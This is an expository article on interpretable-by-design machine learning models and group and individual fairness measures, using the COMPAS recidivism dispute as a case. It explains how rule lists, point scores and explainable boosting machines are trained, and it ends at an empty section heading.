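# Interpretable-by-design models as a route to fairness, and why they have not reached large neural networks

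## Interpretable models and measures of fairness

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine learning model simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it turns an input into a decision. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a score sheet that adds up a handful of points. Developers of large neural networks, the kind behind today's chatbots, have mostly built without such constraints. But researchers often recommend interpretable models for decisions about bail, credit, hiring or medical care, partly in the hope that a model people can read will also be fair. Whether it is depends on how one defines interpretability and fairness, and neither has a single accepted definition.

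### What makes a model readable

Most of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier takes a description of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and payment history, and returns one of a few labels, such as "will default" or "will repay". Many classifiers first compute a score, often an estimated probability, and compare it with a threshold to choose the label. To train a classifier, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes, written as pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs and outcomes, and chooses a family of functions. An algorithm then searches the family for the function h with the smallest share of mistakes, meaning cases where h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ, or the smallest value of some smoother stand-in for that share. This procedure does not take into account whether anyone can understand the resulting classifier.

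An interpretable-by-design (or white-box) model comes from the same search, with an added constraint on the form of the function. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example for credit card customers. The model predicts a default on the next payment if a customer has more than 10 points. Lateness in either of two particular months adds 5 points, and lateness in a third month adds 2. A university education, a high payment in one month and being a woman add 2 points each. The model was right for 80% of customers outside the training data. Anyone can work out its predictions by hand. For example, a man who was late in both of the 5-point months and scores no other points has exactly 10, so the model does not predict a default, but it does predict one for a woman with the same record, because she has 12.

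Nobody can do this exercise with a black-box model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two possible reasons. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, as a deep neural network usually is, or it may be proprietary, so that outsiders never see it.

People often keep a complicated black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which is a second model or procedure, produced after training, that approximates the black box in terms people understand. Rudin argues that the approximation cannot be perfect, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box superfluous. An explanation can also match most of the black box's outputs and still misstate the reasons for them. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the data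 Rudin has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and would then give race as the reason for predictions in which it played no direct part. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends training an interpretable model instead of using a black box.

Transparency, by contrast, means disclosing the model to the people it affects or to the public. A company can keep a three-line rule secret, and publishing every parameter of a neural network does not make it readable. In practice, people often mix these terms. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) counts access to a model, release of its code and documentation of its training among the things a full understanding relies on. This is reasonable for a scientist, but it obscures the difference between a readable model and a published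 one. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and researchers regarded "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable.

### Why interpretability has no agreed measure

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes training as minimising error under the condition that the function is "interpretable" to a particular reader, and describes how to formalise that condition as an open question. This is difficult because interpretability is a relation between a model and a person, while an algorithm needs a quantity it can compute from the model alone.

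*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if translating the model's output into the user's terms always gives the same answer as translating the input into those terms and letting the user reason from there. Formally, τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x, where m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation. Interpretability then varies from one user to another, and it comes in degrees, since the two answers may match for some inputs and differ for others. The definition is almost useless as a direct test because a full check would have to cover every possible input, and even an image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. The paper proposes compressing the input into a much smaller set of variables whose meanings the user shares, so the difficulty becomes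 finding such variables.

Researchers mostly measure interpretability by sparsity, meaning few features, few rules or few non-zero coefficients. Sparsity is easy to compute, and a training algorithm can trade it off against error. Rudin also argues for it on the grounds that people can handle only about 7 ± 2 things in mind at once. But she presents sparsity as useful for tables of meaningful features, not as a definition of interpretability, and holds that no all-purpose definition can exist because what helps a reader differs by domain.

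In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) take the objection further. They review research that uses machine learning to discover physical equations and find that most researchers equate a short equation with an interpretable one, whereas scientists want to understand the mechanism behind the terms. The credit card score sheet has a similar problem. Its six items are few enough for anyone to remember, but they don't explain why a university education should count towards a prediction of default.

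### Measures of fairness

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not depend. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that leaving the attribute out of a model's inputs fails because other inputs, called proxies, can be used to predict it. A postcode, for example, can carry a good deal of information about race. Researchers therefore compare what happens to different groups, using many definitions of fairness. In the formulas below, A is the group (0 or 1), Y the true outcome, Ŷ the model's prediction and S its score.

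Statistical parity asks for equal rates of positive decisions:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The difference between the two groups' rates measures the violation. For the credit card model, it is 4.6 percentage points on the training data, with women predicted to default more often. In hiring, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule" uses the ratio of the rates instead. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to the measure. A firm could satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it hired the same percentage of each group. And if the groups differ in how often they repay loans, the measure rules out even a perfect prediction of who will repay.

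Equal opportunity, which they propose in its place, looks only at people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would in fact repay. It requires equal true positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equal false positive rates are the matching condition for everyone else:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

Together, the two conditions make up "equalized odds". Whether Ŷ = 1 is the favorable prediction depends on the application. It is favorable for a loan, but for a crime-risk score it means "high risk", so the false positives are people who were labeled high risk but did not offend.

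Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. A given score should go with the same frequency of the outcome in every group, for every value s:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1)

A stricter version of calibration also requires the score to equal the frequency of positive outcomes, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 turn out positive. Without calibration, a judge or lender who knows a person's group has a reason to read the same score differently for different groups.

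All these group measures are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning they depend only on joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction. An auditor with the right data can compute them for a neural network as easily as for a list of three rules, so measuring group fairness doesn't require a readable model. This property is also a weakness, because Hardt and colleagues prove that situations people might judge quite differently can produce identical statistics, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. Knowing what the model does with each input might help, although they warn that going beyond the statistics takes subjective interpretation or assumptions about particular features.

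Individual fairness does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people get similar treatment. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, M a rule that assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome, and D a distance between such sets of probabilities. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

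D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Two applicants at distance zero under the metric d must face identical odds. This requirement prevents abuses that statistical parity allows, such as deliberately selecting unqualified members of a minority to justify future discrimination against it. But someone has to decide how similar any two applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues consider justifying such a metric one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could supply the metric, which would be public and open to revision.

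Procedural fairness, finally, concerns how decisions are made. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) describe it in terms of the mechanisms by which decisions are "produced, explained, or acted upon". The idea comes from law and the social sciences. According to the review in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), people in legal, medical and economic settings accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts procedural fairness with distributive fairness, the fairness of outcomes, and describes attempts to measure the former using post-hoc explanations of the model. Any flaws in those explanations also affect the measurements.

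### Why the group measures conflict

Simple arithmetic mostly rules out a model that meets all the group measures at once. For example, suppose that everyone in two groups of 100 people has a score of either 0.6 or 0.2, calibrated in the strict sense in both groups. Fifty people in group 1 and 20 in group 2 have the higher score, which counts as high risk.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6: people (of whom reoffend) | 50 (30) | 20 (12) |
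| Score 0.2: people (of whom reoffend) | 50 (10) | 80 (16) |
| Share who reoffend (base rate) | 40% | 28% |
| Share rated high risk | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |
| True positive rate | 30/40 = 75% | 12/28 = 43% |

The score means the same thing in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get the high-risk label in group 1 as in the other group. Statistical parity also fails, and the true positive rates differ between the groups.

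Suppose a court tries to fix this by labelling only a third of group 1's high scorers, chosen at random. Group 1's false positive rate falls to 11%, the same as group 2's. But its true positive rate falls to 25%, well below group 2's 43%, and people with the same score are treated differently because of their group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the identity behind the example. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

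FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 0.6 in both groups. If PPV is equal and p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that can take any number of values. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out positive, and equal average scores across groups for people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and approximate versions require something close to one of those cases. The proof makes no assumption about how the score is computed, so it applies to a judge's intuition, a neural network and a readable rule list.

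### The COMPAS dispute

Both of these papers respond to the case of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that is widely used in US bail and parole decisions. Its vendor, Northpointe, derives the score from 137 items, which defendants answer or officials take from criminal records. Almost any score of this kind uses age and past crimes. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) say that other items, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, look like direct proxies for socio-economic status. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe told the news organisation ProPublica the basics of the formula but kept the calculations secret. Based on the documentation, Rudin believes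 that COMPAS is a black box because it is secret rather than complex, and that it would be an interpretable model if the company published it.

In May 2016 ProPublica published an investigation of the score, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept only those from the pretrial stage and matched them to criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table gives their error rates for black and white defendants. The shares in the first two percentage rows are calculated from their published counts.

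| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the false positive and false negative rates that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's identity explains how both sides' numbers could be correct. Because the base rates were 51% and 39% and the predictive values were nearly equal, the error rates had to differ somewhat between the groups. She also finds this imbalance at the stricter cut-off that critics preferred.

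The identity does not fix the size of the gap, however. If both groups had the overall false negative rate of 37% and kept the predictive values ProPublica found, their false positive rates would be 39% and 28%, a much narrower gap than the one between 45% and 23%.

ProPublica also ran a regression to show what drove the scores. With prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending held equal, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. The regression was in effect a post-hoc explanation of a secret model, and Rudin and colleagues criticize it as one. They estimated how the score depends on age from the lowest scores at each age, found a bent line where Northpointe's documents describe a straight one, and subtracted it. Adding race as an input then hardly improved their predictions of what remained, though no one outside Northpointe can confirm their reconstruction. They attribute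 ProPublica's result to treating age as linear, which is not quite accurate, since the published regression sorts defendants into three age bands. But they are right that a coefficient on race does not prove that the formula depends on race, because race correlates with age and with questionnaire answers that neither team had.

They also tested a one-line rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The black defendants were younger, with a median age at assessment of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. The rule does not use race, but it produces the same kind of gap that ProPublica reported, about half as large.

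*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica assembled the two-year data set. The error raised the overall rate of reoffending in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are probably too high. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

None of these figures would reflect what happened to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake too late, and because the formula was secret, he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues treat this as procedural unfairness and argue that transparency is itself a kind of fairness.

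### Equally accurate models that disagree

The impossibility results apply to any score, but they do not settle which score to use, and there is usually a choice. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind with an error close to the best one. The name alludes to the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. If H is the family of models, L(h) the error of model h on the training data, h* the model with the lowest error and ε a small margin, then

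Rashomon set = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

Jabbar Zare and colleagues set the margin as a percentage of the best model's error instead, which changes the numbers but not the idea.

Models in the set can disagree about many people. Two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about a case only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. A model in the set can therefore differ from the best model, h*, on at most a 2L(h*) + ε share of cases, and Langlade and colleagues note that this limit is tight. If the best model's error is 10%, a nearly equal model can differ from it on about 20% of cases, and if the error is 25%, on about half. Among 1,000 loan applicants, a 10% error could mean that about 200 people's loans depend on which of the two models the bank picked.

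The mistakes can also affect different groups. If one model wrongly denies credit mostly to women and another wrongly denies it to as many men, they are equally accurate, but their equal opportunity gaps point in opposite directions. This matters legally in the United States, where an employer whose hiring produces unequal results can plead "business necessity". According to Langlade and colleagues, a key part of that defence is showing that no alternative policy would achieve the same objectives with less discriminatory impact. An employer who has trained only one model has no evidence about the alternatives.

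## How rule lists, point scores and additive models are trained

Rule lists and point scores consist of discrete parts that can't be adjusted gradually, so a training algorithm has to choose among an enormous number of combinations. Additive models are easier to train because they consist of curves, which an algorithm can improve in small steps, but they usually give a person more to read.

### Rule lists

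A rule list is a series of if-then rules with a default prediction at the end. The first rule that fits a case determines its prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best possible list for a given dataset and set of candidate rules.

One of their tests used ProPublica's data from Broward County, with complete records for 6,907 people. The researchers turned each record into 13 yes-or-no features, such as being 18 to 20 years old or having more than three prior offences. They combined these into conditions with at most two parts, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", which gave about 122 candidates. CORELS can only choose among the candidates and put them in order, so it cannot use a cut-off at age 24, even if that would work better, unless someone supplies it. Each rule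 predicts the more common outcome among the training cases that reach it and meet its condition.

CORELS looks for the list d with the lowest value of

R(d) = (share of training cases that d gets wrong) + λK

where K is the number of rules, not counting the default, and λ is a penalty that the developer sets. With λ = 0.005 and 1,000 training cases, each rule costs as much as five mistakes, so an extra rule only improves the list if it removes at least six. On the 6,217 people in each of the Broward County training sets, it has to remove at least 32. With this setting, CORELS typically found the following list:

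1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict reoffending within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

The list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will reoffend, because he meets the condition of rule 1, which does not consider prior offences. It predicts that a 24-year-old woman with three prior offences will not reoffend, because rule 1 doesn't apply to her, she is too old for rule 2, and she has one offence too few for rule 3. Two years earlier, with the same record, she would have met the condition of rule 2. A person can work out these predictions without a calculator, and the list is about as accurate as COMPAS on these data. When the researchers supplied race as an additional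 feature, none of the best lists used it.

Checking every possible rule list would find the best one, but the time this takes grows quickly with the length of the list. With 300 candidate conditions, there are 300 × 299 × 298 × 297 ordered lists of four, or about 7.9 billion. A computer that checked a million lists per second would need over two hours for these and almost four weeks for the lists of five.

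CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, starting with the empty list and adding one rule at a time. For each partial list it computes a lower bound on R, which no list that begins with the same rules can beat:

b = (share of all training cases that the rules so far get wrong) + λK

Adding rules cannot undo these mistakes, because the earlier rules already classify those cases. If b is no lower than the R of the best list found so far, CORELS discards the partial list and every list that begins with it.

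For example, suppose the best list so far has three rules and makes 330 mistakes on 1,000 cases. With λ = 0.005, its R is 0.330 + 0.015 = 0.345. If a partial list of two rules makes 337 mistakes, its lower bound is 0.337 + 0.010 = 0.347, so CORELS can drop it. With 300 candidates, this removes 298 × 297 = 88,506 four-rule lists that begin with it. A two-rule partial list with 332 mistakes has a bound of only 0.342, but any longer list that begins with it has at least one more rule, which adds at least 0.005 and raises the bound to at least 0.347, so CORELS can drop all of its extensions.

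Other bounds shrink the search further. Every rule in the best list must correctly decide at least a share λ of the cases (five out of 1,000 in the example), since otherwise deleting it would improve the list. The same three rules cover the same people in any order, leaving the same cases for later rules, so CORELS only needs to keep the best order. With 100 candidates and up to five rules, this reduces the number of lists to evaluate from about 9.1 billion to about 390 million. Finally, some mistakes are unavoidable. If 40 people match exactly the same candidate conditions and 12 of them reoffended, every possible list gets at least 12 of the 40 wrong. CORELS adds such mistakes to the lower bound whenever the rules so far do not cover these people.

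When no partial lists remain, CORELS has examined or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best list it found is optimal. Angelino and colleagues call this a certificate of optimality. The proof applies only to the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will work well for new people or that the data are right. In this case, 46% of the people count as reoffenders, so the data probably contain the assembly error described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, and the list would be provably the best one for partly wrong data.

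Most of the computing time goes into proving that a list is the best one. Angelino and colleagues also trained lists to predict whether New York police officers would find a weapon on a person they had stopped, using 46 candidate conditions and about 50,000 training records. With λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list, which had three rules, in less than a hundredth of a second, but needed another 70 seconds to prove that it was the best. With λ = 0.0025, which allows longer lists, the best lists had 6 to 10 rules, and the whole run took about 27 minutes. A user who does not need the proof can stop early and will often already have the best list, but cannot be sure of it.

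### Optimal search and greedy trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Every rule list is a decision tree of a special shape, and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list. Unlike CORELS, well-known tree algorithms such as CART and C4.5 are greedy. They pick the single question that best separates the outcomes, split the data by the answer, and repeat this within each part. They don't go back and look for a better first question. This makes them fast, but the user does not learn how far the result is from the best tree of the same size.

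Greedy growth can go wrong when two features only matter in combination. Suppose 400 borrowers fall into four equal groups, depending on whether they rent their home and whether they are self-employed. The ones who default are the renters who are not self-employed and the homeowners who are. Half of the renters and half of the homeowners default, so splitting on renting alone does not help predict default. The same is true of self-employment. A greedy algorithm would therefore start with any third feature that happens to correlate slightly with default. A search over whole trees would find the tree that splits on renting and then on self-employment, which classifies every borrower correctly.

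It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Angelino and colleagues argue that interpretable models have to be so small that they need heavy optimisation, and that shortcuts tend to produce models that are inaccurate or too large. But in their test on the Broward County data, the shortcut methods CART and C4.5 were about as accurate on new cases as CORELS, and results varied far more between random splits of the data than between algorithms. The shortcuts did worse on size, and on the New York data C4.5 produced large trees at every setting tested. So the stronger arguments for optimal search seem to be that it can keep a model short, and that the user knows when no better short model exists.

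### Point scores

Point scores are much older than machine learning. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) mentions a 1928 model of parole violations. Its main example is CHADS₂, which doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the items and the points.

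Other scores are made by fitting a linear model to data and rounding its coefficients to whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, cite the intensive care score SAPS II, whose developers multiplied each coefficient by 10 and rounded the result. Rounding each coefficient separately can remove small effects that add up. For example, three coefficients of 0.4 all round to zero, although together the three features add 1.2 to the score. Multiplying by 10 first reduces this loss, but people then have to add larger numbers.

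The method that Ustun and Rudin propose instead, called SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), searches directly for the best whole numbers. Let xᵢ be the features of case i, with an extra constant feature that plays the role of the threshold, and let w be the list of points. The outcome yᵢ is +1 or −1, and the prediction is the sign of the total score w·xᵢ. SLIM then solves

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≤ 0] + C₀‖w‖₀ + ε‖w‖₁

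with every wⱼ a whole number, for example from −10 to 10

The first term is the share of mistakes, because yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is positive only when the score has the right sign. The term ‖w‖₀ counts the features with non-zero points, so C₀ works like λ in CORELS. If C₀ is 0.01, SLIM leaves out any feature that does not improve training accuracy by more than one percentage point. The last term adds up the sizes of the points, and its weight ε is so small that it only breaks ties. For example, giving two items 1 point each produces the same predictions as giving them 2 points each and doubling the threshold, so SLIM chooses the smaller numbers.

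This is an integer program, a type of problem for which general-purpose software exists. To count the mistakes, the program contains a variable zᵢ for each case, which can only be 0 or 1, and a constraint

Mᵢzᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)

Here γ is a small positive margin. If the score has the right sign by at least that margin, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and zᵢ can be 0. Otherwise zᵢ has to be 1, which counts as a mistake. Mᵢ is a constant large enough that the constraint can be satisfied even in the worst case, and it can be calculated exactly because the points have fixed limits. The software then uses branch and bound, much as CORELS does. Users can add their own requirements, such as at most 10 features or a limit on the false positive rate. The credit card score sheet from the previous section comes from a modified version of SLIM.

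SLIM optimises yes-or-no decisions at a single threshold, and its totals do not translate into probabilities. For many purposes a doctor or judge wants to know how high the risk is. RiskSLIM, the subject of Ustun and Rudin's 2016 paper, therefore treats the total as log-odds, so that the estimated risk is

Pr(yᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·xᵢ))

A total of −3 means a risk of about 5%, −2 about 12%, −1 about 27% and 0 exactly 50%. In the objective, the logistic loss replaces the count of mistakes:

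minimise (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ))) + C₀‖w‖₀

with every wⱼ a whole number, for example from −5 to 5

This loss is larger the more confident a wrong prediction is, which pushes the estimated risks towards the observed frequencies. The loss is also curved, and general-purpose software for curved problems with whole numbers is slow even on small data sets. Ustun and Rudin replace the curve with flat planes that touch it from below. Their algorithm solves this easier problem, computes the true loss at the solution, and adds a new plane that touches the loss there. Because the planes never rise above the true loss, the easier problem gives a lower bound on the best possible objective, and the best score found so far gives an upper bound. The optimality gap is the relative difference between these bounds, and when it reaches zero, the score is provably the best one.

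The basic version of this method tends to stall because the easier problem gets harder with each plane added. On an artificial data set with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it got stuck at the 86th round, and after six hours its best score was still poor. The improved version splits up the space of possible points, as branch and bound does, and adds a plane whenever it finds a whole-number solution, so it never has to solve a difficult intermediate problem completely. On the same data, it came within 10% of the optimum after 9 minutes and found the optimum after 234 minutes.

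Ustun and Rudin point out that the certificate helps a developer work out why a score sheet performs badly. A developer who relied on rounding cannot tell whether the rounding or overly strict requirements are to blame. If the score is provably optimal, the requirements must be to blame, assuming that performance on the training data carries over to new cases. A hospital that insists on five items can then find out what a sixth would gain.

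### Searching for all the good models

These algorithms return one best model, but as the previous section explained, many others may be almost as accurate. Branch and bound can collect them with a small change. Normally, the algorithm discards a partial model as soon as its lower bound reaches the best result. To find the whole Rashomon set, it discards a partial model only if the bound exceeds the best result by more than the set's margin ε. According to Langlade and colleagues, researchers have done this for rule lists, rule sets and decision trees, but there can be too many models to compute or store.

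Langlade and colleagues' 2025 method avoids listing the models. For point scores, it first solves the SLIM problem without the sparsity penalty to find the lowest possible error rate. It then solves a second integer program twice, to find the models with the highest and lowest values of another property, such as the gap in positive predictions between two groups. Both models must have an error rate at most ε above the minimum and no more than a fixed number of non-zero points. The two values give the property's full range across the Rashomon set. Langlade and colleagues also apply the method to decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin.

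Earlier methods of this kind mostly measured error with smooth approximations such as the logistic loss. Langlade and colleagues count actual mistakes, and argue that the approximations make the Rashomon set look smaller than it is. A full list of models is still more useful for people who want to browse the alternatives, because the two-step method returns only the extremes.

### Additive models

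An additive model has a separate function for each input and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". β₀ is a constant, and the link function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the log-odds. Suppose a model of loan default starts from β₀ = −2.0, and one applicant gets +0.5 for her age, +1.2 for late payments and −0.4 for her income. Her total is −0.7, which corresponds to a default probability of about 33%. A RiskSLIM-style risk score is a special case in which every function is a step function with whole-number steps.

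According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s. The classical versions use smooth curves, which makes them more flexible than linear models. The effect of age, for example, can rise and then level off. But the effect of one feature cannot depend on the value of another. In the earlier example of the 400 borrowers, the model would need high totals for people who rent or are self-employed but not both, and low totals for people with both characteristics or neither. This is impossible because the two high totals contain the same four function values as the two low ones, so both pairs must have the same sum.

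A function of two inputs solves this problem. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trace the idea to a 2013 model called GA²M, which adds selected pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can read a pairwise term as a coloured grid with one input on each axis. A term with three inputs is much harder to display, so additive models usually stop at pairs. Because 30 features form 435 pairs, the training algorithm has to pick the few that matter.

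Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released a fast implementation of this model, the explainable boosting machine, in the free software package *InterpretML*. Boosting builds a model from many small trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by earlier trees. Ordinary boosting lets every tree use any of the features, so nobody can tell afterwards what a single feature contributes. In an explainable boosting machine, each tree for the one-input curves may use only one feature.

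Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, describe the training step by step:

1. Divide the values of each numerical feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases, and set every curve to zero.
2. Grow a small tree that uses only the first feature and predicts the residuals, meaning the differences between the true outcomes and the current predictions.
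3. Multiply the tree's output by a small number, the learning rate, and add the result to the curve for that feature.
4. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the next feature. After the last one, start again with the first, for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose a company wants to predict how many days late its customers pay, and customers under 25 pay 10 days later than the current model predicts. With a learning rate of 0.01, the curve for age rises by 0.1 days over that range, and the next feature is fitted to the remaining 9.9 days. If age is the only feature that explains the difference, the unexplained part shrinks by 1% per round, to 3.7 days after 100 rounds and 0.5 days after 300. If length of credit history explains the difference equally well, the two features share the effect. With a large learning rate, whichever feature was fitted first would account for nearly all of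 it.

After the last round, the algorithm adds up all the trees for each feature, which leaves a table with one value per bin. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds for the best results in the 2019 version of the software. With 30 features this means 150,000 trees, even before the software repeats the process on resampled data, but the reader sees only 30 curves. To make a prediction, the software looks up one value per feature and adds them, which is very fast. Training is slower than for comparable black-box methods.

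The curves are the whole model, not a post-hoc explanation of it. In a model that Nori and colleagues trained on census data to predict who has a high income, the curve for age climbs steeply between 20 and 50. For an individual, a bar chart shows how much each feature added to or subtracted from the score, and in one of their examples income from capital gains outweighs everything else. These plots give a reader more to take in than a rule list does. Wang, Han and colleagues trained both RiskSLIM scores and explainable boosting machines, among other models, for *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020). Some of their interpretable models fit into a table on a single page, but others needed a set of plots. A reader also has to remember that each curve describes the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. When age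 and credit history are correlated, neither curve alone shows how much older customers differ from younger ones.

People can edit the curves directly because they are tables of numbers. A lender may want the predicted risk never to fall as the number of late payments rises, even if the training data contain a dip by chance. Nori and colleagues note that users can impose this constraint, called monotonicity, after training. It is particularly useful for their version of the method, which adds random noise to protect people's privacy, because the noise can leave bumps in the curves. A standard way to remove a dip is isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. If a curve should only rise and four equally large bins have the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The edit does not adjust the other curves, so the model may fit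 the data slightly less well than one trained with the constraint from the start.

Explainable boosting machines have no certificate of optimality, and their small trees are usually built greedily. This matters less than it does for rule lists. Once the bins, features and pairs are fixed, the logistic loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum, and enough rounds will lead close to the best fit. A greedy choice of pairs can still miss a useful one.

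A more practical gap is that a curve does not show how much of its shape is noise. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) changes the training so that statisticians can analyse the result. In each round, the algorithm picks a feature at random, fits a tree to the residuals of a random part of the data, and averages the tree into the curve instead of adding it on top. In round b the new curve is

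f ← ((b − 1)/b) f + (1/b) t

where t is the new tree, after centring it and capping extreme values. Because each tree fits only what the current average leaves unexplained, with a single feature the average settles at about half of the true effect. The algorithm makes up for this by doubling the curves at the end.

Neural additive models replace the trees with small neural networks, one for each feature or pair of features. Gao and colleagues name GAMI-Net (2021) and NODE-GAM (2022) as examples. A network with one input can be understood from its graph, which shows its output for every value of that input, even though its weights are hard to interpret.

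### How much data the methods can handle

The table lists data sizes from the works above. They are not hard limits, and most of them come from older computers and software.

| Method | Data | What slows training down most |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS | 6,217 cases with about 122 candidate conditions; 566,839 cases with 28 | Candidate conditions and length of the list |
| SLIM | Thousands of cases with tens to hundreds of features | One yes-or-no variable per case |
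| RiskSLIM | 50,000 cases with 20 features | Number of features |
| Explainable boosting machines | 284,807 cases with 30 features | Number of features and rounds |

The SLIM figures come from *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* by Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), who say this is more than most medical studies need. The larger CORELS figure includes repeated records because the researchers resampled the data to make up for having few stops in which police found a weapon.

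Except for SLIM, the methods handle additional cases better than additional features. In RiskSLIM, the integer program for 20 features has 43 variables whether there are a thousand cases or a million, and extra cases only add to the time it takes to compute each cutting plane. Extra features multiply the combinations that the software has to rule out. For explainable boosting machines, the computation for single-feature curves grows in proportion to the number of features, but the number of possible pairs grows with its square. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 possible pairs, and even without any pairs, a reader would have 1,000 curves to look at.

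## Whether an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box

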